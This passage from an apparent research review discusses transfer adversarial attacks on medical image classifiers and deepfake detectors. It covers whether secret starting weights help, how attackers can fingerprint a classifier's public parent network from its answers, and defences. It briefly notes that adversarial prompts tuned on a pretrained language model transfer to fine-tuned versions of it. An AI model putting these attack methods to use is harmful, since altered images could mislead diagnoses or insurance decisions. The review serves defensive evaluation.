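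Their results on class balance may matter more for medicine, where disease rates vary widely between hospitals. They trained some networks to tell men from women using four pictures of women for every picture of a man. It was always easy to make these networks mistake a man, the rare class, for a woman, whatever the balance of the surrogate's data, but extremely difficult to make them mistake a woman for a man. Disease is usually the rare class in medical data, so it may be easier to hide a disease than to make a healthy patient's image look diseased. But developers often correct for imbalance during training, which could weaken the effect.

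*Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (Serrano, Umlil and Thomas, 2026) extends this work to deepfake detectors and seems to offer exact figures for a mismatched dataset. It tests five detectors with PGD, FGSM and FPBA. FPBA is designed for attacking fake-image detectors and also alters the image's frequency pattern. FaceForensics++ and Celeb-DF are two public collections of real and manipulated faces. The table shows the percentage of attacked images that the target misclassified.

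| Images attacked | Attack computed on | PGD | FGSM | FPBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceForensics++ | The target itself | 99.6 | 71.7 | 85.8 |
| FaceForensics++ | A different architecture | 89.8 | 56.5 | 59.9 |
| Celeb-DF | The target itself | 65.1 | 48.4 | 45.5 |
| Celeb-DF | A different architecture | 66.7 | 49.2 | 51.5 |

Serrano and colleagues trained every detector, both surrogates and targets, on FaceForensics++. In the two Celeb-DF rows, which they call "cross-dataset", only the attacked images came from Celeb-DF. They conclude that attackers do not need the defender's data distribution, but they never tested a surrogate trained on different data from the target.

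The lower success rates on Celeb-DF don't measure what an attacker loses by training on another source. PGD's success fell from 99.6% to 65.1% on Celeb-DF even though it used the target's own weights in both cases, so a mismatch between surrogate and target can't be the reason. The detectors were already worse on Celeb-DF, with an average AUC of 79.8% compared with 95.4%, but that doesn't explain the drop because it should have raised the share of misclassified images. Oddly, attacks from a different architecture also did slightly better on Celeb-DF than attacks using the target itself.

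The deepfake study by Mamede and colleagues, which did vary the detectors' training data, remains the better guide.

### High success rates without medical training

Curl and colleagues report results on CheXpert and on DermaMNIST, a set of skin-lesion images in seven classes. The average success rate of attacks transferred from one convolutional network to another was 52.8% on CheXpert and 95.4% on DermaMNIST. These rates are not evidence that skin classifiers are far more exposed to transfer than chest classifiers.

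However, these were ImageNet networks without medical training, and any wrong label counted as a success, even if it was already wrong before the attack. A network that picks one of seven skin diagnoses at random is wrong 86% of the time without an attack. If the networks kept their original ImageNet outputs, they would almost always have been wrong. The attack may therefore have caused very little of the 95.4% rate.

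The low CheXpert figure of 52.8% is also hard to interpret. CheXpert has 14 findings that can occur together, and a network guessing yes or no for each would be wrong about half the time. Attacks on transformers succeeded 100% of the time on the same images, whether or not the attacker used the target's weights. Curl and colleagues attribute the contrast to the way multiple labels interact with architecture. Differences in the untrained networks' default answers could also produce it, and clean accuracy would help distinguish these explanations.

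An attack that combined the gradients of several networks had a black-box success rate of 92.3%, compared with about 81% for each of the other methods, but this probably isn't evidence of strong transfer. According to the paper, the attack combined all the surrogates of one family, and the targets came from the same family. If so, the target's own gradients helped to build the attack, and the label "black-box" is misleading.

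Transfer between medical classifiers can be measured only if the surrogate and the target have both learned the medical task. The count must include only images the target classified correctly before the attack, as it did in Mamede and colleagues' work.

### Skin lesions

The main public source of skin-lesion images is the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) archive, which pools images from clinics in several countries. HAM10000, a widely used part of the archive, contains about 10,000 magnified photographs from Austria and Australia, and DermaMNIST is a version of this set. Laboratory examination of tissue confirmed the diagnosis for more than half of the lesions in HAM10000. The other diagnoses rely on follow-up visits, expert agreement or a specialised microscope. The labels are therefore more direct than those of the chest collections, which come mostly from written reports,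 but the strength of the evidence varies between images.

None of the skin classifier studies described so far trained a surrogate on one image collection and a target on another, which is the comparison needed here. None of them varied the starting weights and the source of the training images together, either.

ISIC pools images from different clinics, so if researchers split them at random, most clinics will contribute to both halves. The surrogate will then learn from the same cameras and diagnostic habits as the target. To avoid this overlap, researchers would need to keep all of a clinic's images in the same half.

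## Whether developers should avoid public weights or keep designs secret

A surrogate works best when it resembles the target, so a developer can defend against transfer attacks by building an unusual classifier, hiding how they built it, or both. Bortsova and colleagues recommend both for systems headed for clinical use whose users may have a motive, financial or otherwise, to manipulate the output and may be able to alter the input unnoticed. A classifier that helps an insurer decide whether to pay for treatment would qualify if the clinic that receives the payment also uploads the images.

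They advise developers of medical image classifiers not to publish the architecture, the starting weights, the names of any public training datasets, or details of the patients, scanners and protocols behind the data. They also suggest relying less on standard components, for example by designing a custom architecture or starting training from random weights instead of ImageNet weights. They regard these steps as additions to explicit defences against attacks, and would change the components only if accuracy stays about the same and development does not slow much.

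They make an exception for evaluation, saying that developers should still disclose how they tested a classifier and on what data, because secrecy there would make it harder to check that the system is safe. This exception conflicts with the rest of the advice. Developers often test on held-out images from the collection they trained on, as Bortsova and colleagues did, so naming the test set reveals the training set. Outside evaluators also need to know which public images a developer used for training to avoid testing on the same ones.

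### The accuracy cost of random starting weights

Giving up ImageNet weights lowered the clean AUC from 0.94 to 0.86 on retinal images and from 0.78 to 0.75 on chest X-rays. The retinal drop means that the classifier wrongly ranked 14% of pairs of diseased and healthy images instead of 6%. With only 3,906 retinal images for training and validation, giving up the weights lowered the AUC from 0.88 to 0.61.

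The loss in AUC affects every patient, whether or not anyone attacks the classifier. A crude way to weigh it against the benefit is to assume that an attacker alters some batches of images and average the AUC over all batches. With the large retinal training set, random starting weights lower AUC by 0.08 on clean batches and raise it by 0.44 on attacked ones. They therefore raise the average AUC only if the attacker alters more than 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.44) of the batches, or about 15%. The table repeats the calculation for the other cases, using the AUCs that Bortsova and colleagues published for surrogates with the target's architecture and type of starting weights.

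| Images | Target's training set | Clean AUC, ImageNet / random | AUC under attack, ImageNet / random | Random weights pay off if attacks affect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina | Large | 0.94 / 0.86 | 0.00 / 0.44 | over 15% of batches |
| Retina | Small | 0.88 / 0.61 | 0.13 / 0.60 | over 36% |
| Chest | Large | 0.78 / 0.75 | 0.31 / 0.48 | over 15% |
| Chest | Small | 0.69 / 0.64 | 0.58 / 0.63 | over 50% |
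| Pathology | Large | 0.87 / 0.87 | 0.61 / 0.41 | never |
| Pathology | Small | 0.79 / 0.81 | 0.73 / 0.78 | always |

These thresholds are high. For comparison, Bortsova and colleagues cite an estimate that fraud and error together consume about 6% of the world's health spending, and only a small part of that could involve altered images. The calculation treats a wrong answer caused by fraud as no worse than an honest mistake, and someone who considers fraud worse would accept a lower threshold. In pathology, a developer with plenty of data who dropped ImageNet weights as advised would have made the classifier easier to attack without improving its accuracy.

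Longer training can sometimes recover the accuracy lost by starting from random weights. Minagi and colleagues trained randomly initialized networks for six times as long, and these were about as accurate as the pretrained ones on retinal scans (95.3% against 95.5%) and chest X-rays (97.8% against 97.6%), even though the chest training set had only 1,800 images. The skin network was still much less accurate than its pretrained counterpart, and Minagi and colleagues doubt that developers would accept the extra computing.

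### The dispute over secrecy

Security researchers generally distrust protection that depends on a hidden design. Carlini and colleagues follow Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from nineteenth-century cryptography, and assume that the attacker knows exactly how a defence works. They assume this even when the attacker cannot read the model's weights, though they accept that a defender may keep some limited information secret. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) argues that a convincing threat model should at least let the attacker query the model and know its architecture and training algorithm. By this standard, Bortsova and colleagues simulated too weak an attacker, because theirs cannot send queries and sometimes has the wrong architecture.

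The argument for assuming a well-informed attacker is that a classifier that resists someone who can read its weights will also resist someone who cannot, but the reverse does not follow. Robustness measured this way still holds if details of the classifier leak.

Bortsova and colleagues accept worst-case testing as the way to find out how a system would fare against the strongest attacker. They also want estimates for the attackers a system is likely to meet, especially when a company privately tests its own closed product. Such estimates can help developers compare designs when a worst-case test cannot. Finlayson and colleagues found that an attacker with full access can reduce the AUC to zero. If that happened with both ImageNet and random weights, the scores would not help a developer choose between them.

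Both kinds of test are useful, but a developer should not present an estimate for likely attackers as proof of security, because it is valid only while the design stays secret. A classifier's starting weights are also a poor secret, because developers choose them from a short list of popular files and have to retrain and retest the classifier to switch. A cryptographic key, by comparison, has far too many possible values to guess, and its owner can replace it quickly if it leaks.

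### Identifying the public parent from a classifier's answers

An attacker who can query a classifier may be able to identify the public network its developer started from. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2021) showed how to do this using only the labels a classifier returns, in *Teacher Model Fingerprinting Attacks Against Transfer Learning*.

The attacker downloads the networks the developer might have used. For each one, they take an ordinary photograph and compute a second image that produces nearly the same internal features in that network, though it may look like noise to a person. They then submit both images to the classifier. If the developer built it on that network, the two images should usually get the same label. The attacker repeats this with many pairs and picks the network with the most matches.

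Chen and colleagues tested 126 classifiers built on seven public networks, for tasks such as reading digits and tagging faces. Their method identified the right parent network every time, using 50 pairs of images per candidate, or 700 queries in total. Two of the seven were AlexNets trained by different organizations, so the method can distinguish between weight files as well as architectures. It also correctly found no parent for 31 of 36 classifiers trained from random weights. An attacker could therefore often tell that a developer had avoided the popular weights, though the method can also find no parent when the real one is missing from the attacker's list.

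The method would probably work less well on medical classifiers, which Chen and colleagues did not test. All 126 classifiers kept their parent's layers frozen, and the method became less accurate as developers retrained more of those layers. The evidence weakened most for networks with batch normalization, which rescales signals using running averages, because those averages shift when the network trains on new images. DenseNet-121, one of the two architectures in the 2021 medical study, uses batch normalization.

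Classifiers with only two possible answers, such as one that decides whether diabetic eye disease needs referral, are also harder to trace, because unrelated images often get the same label by chance. In a task to tell cats from dogs, pairs made for VGG19 matched 66% to 86% of the time on classifiers actually built on VGG16. With 100 classes, they matched only 4% to 13% of the time.

Developers can also interfere with the method. In a test on 21 classifiers, cropping each submitted image slightly and resizing it reduced correct identifications from 21 to 13, but lowered average accuracy from 77.5% to 72.3%. Without lowering accuracy, retraining the whole network to push its internal features away from its parent's reduced correct identifications to 7, compared with the 3 expected from guessing among seven candidates.

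Researchers have since developed similar tests for language models. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) presents a test that uses only queries and relies on the observation that a fine-tuned model's outputs often stay close to its parent's. Attackers can use a language model's parent too. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) cites evidence that adversarial prompts optimized on a pretrained model work better on its fine-tuned descendants than prompts optimized on unrelated models.

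### How much disclosure gives away

Keeping a design secret may offer little protection if attackers can guess it. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, measured how much it helps to hide whether a model has a defence against adversarial images. They ran nine transfer attacks on 181 image classifiers for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Attackers usually did better when their surrogate and the target both had a defence or both lacked one. Under one strong attack on CIFAR-10, defended targets misclassified 29.5% of images if the surrogate was also defended and 15.7% if it was not.

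Fenaux and colleagues then treated the choice as a game. With secrecy, the developer and attacker choose at the same time, and the developer can pick at random. With disclosure, the attacker chooses after learning the developer's choice. Disclosure helped the attacker in 11 of 18 combinations of attack and dataset, but never by more than about one percentage point. When the attacker could also choose the best of the nine attacks, disclosure made no difference on CIFAR-10 and added 0.18 points on ImageNet. The effect is small because a defended model is nearly always the better choice for the developer, so attackers would expect one anyway.

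The same calculation is possible for starting weights, using the AUCs from the 2021 medical study for networks with the same architecture:

| Images | ImageNet target, ImageNet surrogate | ImageNet target, random surrogate | Random target, ImageNet surrogate | Random target, random surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| Chest | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.48 |
| Pathology | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.41 |

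If the developer of a retinal classifier must disclose the starting weights and cares only about attacks, random weights are the better choice, with an AUC of 0.44 under attack. If the weights are secret, the developer does best by using ImageNet weights about 19% of the time, which gives an average AUC of 0.51 whichever surrogate the attacker picks. On chest X-rays, secrecy raises the AUC from 0.48 to 0.51. In pathology it adds nothing, because ImageNet weights do at least as well as random ones against either surrogate. Secrecy raises the AUC by at most 0.07, and the retinal and chest classifiers still do about as well as guessing.

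Secrecy protects a classifier more when attackers guess its initial weights wrong. Attackers today would probably assume ImageNet weights, so hiding the use of those weights offers almost no protection. If a developer had secretly used random weights for a retinal classifier, its AUC under attack would be 0.63 instead of 0.44. This advantage would disappear if many developers did the same, because attackers would start using randomly initialized surrogates too.

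Developers can limit what they publish and still be open with regulators. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) makes non-binding recommendations on what a company should submit when it seeks to market a device. These documents help the agency judge safety and effectiveness, and preparing them does not require a company to publish its design. Some information does have to go beyond the agency. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, companies that agree with the FDA on a plan for later changes take on labelling or notification requirements for those changes.

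### Robust weights and safer fine-tuning

Developers could keep the benefits of pretraining by starting from a network that has learned to resist attacks through adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training data. Bortsova and colleagues discuss a 2019 study by Hendrycks and colleagues, in which adversarial pretraining on ImageNet made networks more robust to attackers with full access, provided that the later fine-tuning was also adversarial. Bortsova and colleagues left open whether it would help against attacks made on surrogate networks. Training on a large and varied set of attacked images might make the target more robust, but an attacker could start from the same robust weights.

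The results from Fenaux and colleagues suggest that the benefit can outweigh the risk. On CIFAR-10, the most damaging combination of attack and surrogate made undefended targets misclassify 98% of images and defended ones 29%. On ImageNet, the figures were 71% and 36%. Attackers could use defended surrogates in both cases. The defended models misclassified more clean images, 12% against 6% on CIFAR-10 and 28% against 24% on ImageNet, but the defense gave far more protection than secrecy did. The experiment used everyday pictures, though, and did not test whether the protection persists after fine-tuning on medical images.

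Other methods change the fine-tuning itself. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples*, first tested common defences against an attacker who has the public network. They tried 19 ways of distorting the input, such as blurring and compression. One of their two attacks still succeeded more than 40% of the time against every distortion, even at the highest strength. When they adversarially trained only the new output layer, attacks still succeeded more than 50% of the time on average, because the attacker still had most of the target's weights.

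Their own method, Gen-AF, first trains the whole network on attacked images, changing the inherited layers much more slowly than the new ones. A penalty keeps the features of different images in roughly the same positions relative to one another, so that the network does not lose what it learned in pretraining. Gen-AF then measures how much each layer contributes to robustness and retrains only the least important layers on clean images to recover accuracy.

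Zhou and colleagues tested Gen-AF on six collections of everyday pictures, digits and traffic signs. Against the universal patterns of Ban and Dong, networks built on ten encoders pretrained on CIFAR-10 had average robust accuracies of 61% to 88%, although one combination of encoder and task reached only 14%. These figures may overstate robustness. In another test, an encoder pretrained on ImageNet reached 91% on attacked animal pictures, while ordinary fine-tuning of the same encoder had given only 65% on clean ones. Either Gen-AF greatly improved clean accuracy too, or the robust accuracy measure leaves out images the network already misclassified.

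Gen-AF keeps much of what the network inherited. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Defeating Misclassification Attacks Against Transfer Learning*, instead tried to break the resemblance to the parent. They trained many small networks, each to separate two classes, and removed the connections rarely used for those classes. A few of these networks check each of the main classifier's answers, and the system rejects the image if any disagrees. With five checkers, it rejected over 91% of adversarial images in face and traffic-sign recognition. Two earlier defences, one of which pushes the network's features away from its parent's, stopped only about 20% to 40% of untargeted attacks. Hiding a classifier's parent well may therefore do little to stop attacks.

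The checking system would be hard to use for many medical tasks. The face task has 83 classes, so each answer has 82 possible checkers. The system picks a few at random, which makes it hard to fool them all. A classifier that only separates diseased from healthy images has two classes, so it has only one checker. Neither Wu and colleagues nor Zhou and colleagues tested medical images, and both focused on attacks built from the public parent. Their results do not show how well these methods would stop an attacker who fine-tunes a separate surrogate on medical data.

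### Medical weights as a new shared starting point

Minagi and colleagues suggest pretraining on large numbers of unlabelled medical images instead of everyday photographs, but they did not test this. Surrogate attacks worked against classifiers with medical pretraining in *S4ST* and the 2026 pathology study. Neither study compared medical weights with ImageNet weights in otherwise identical targets, so medical pretraining might still reduce transfer somewhat. It can also lower accuracy, as Rahman and Bagci found when they tried chest X-ray weights on dental images.

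Popular medical weights would also create the same problem. If most chest X-ray developers started from the same public network, attackers would download it instead of an ImageNet network. Their attacks might work better, because a network already trained on X-rays may need little further training. Some developers leave such a network unchanged and add only a simple classifier on top, as in the pathology study. An attacker who downloads that network has nearly all of the target's weights.

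A hospital group with a large archive could pretrain on its own scans and keep the weights private. Attackers would then have no weights to download, but they could still train the same architecture on similar public images. In the 2021 study, using other patients' images weakened such attacks but did not stop them.
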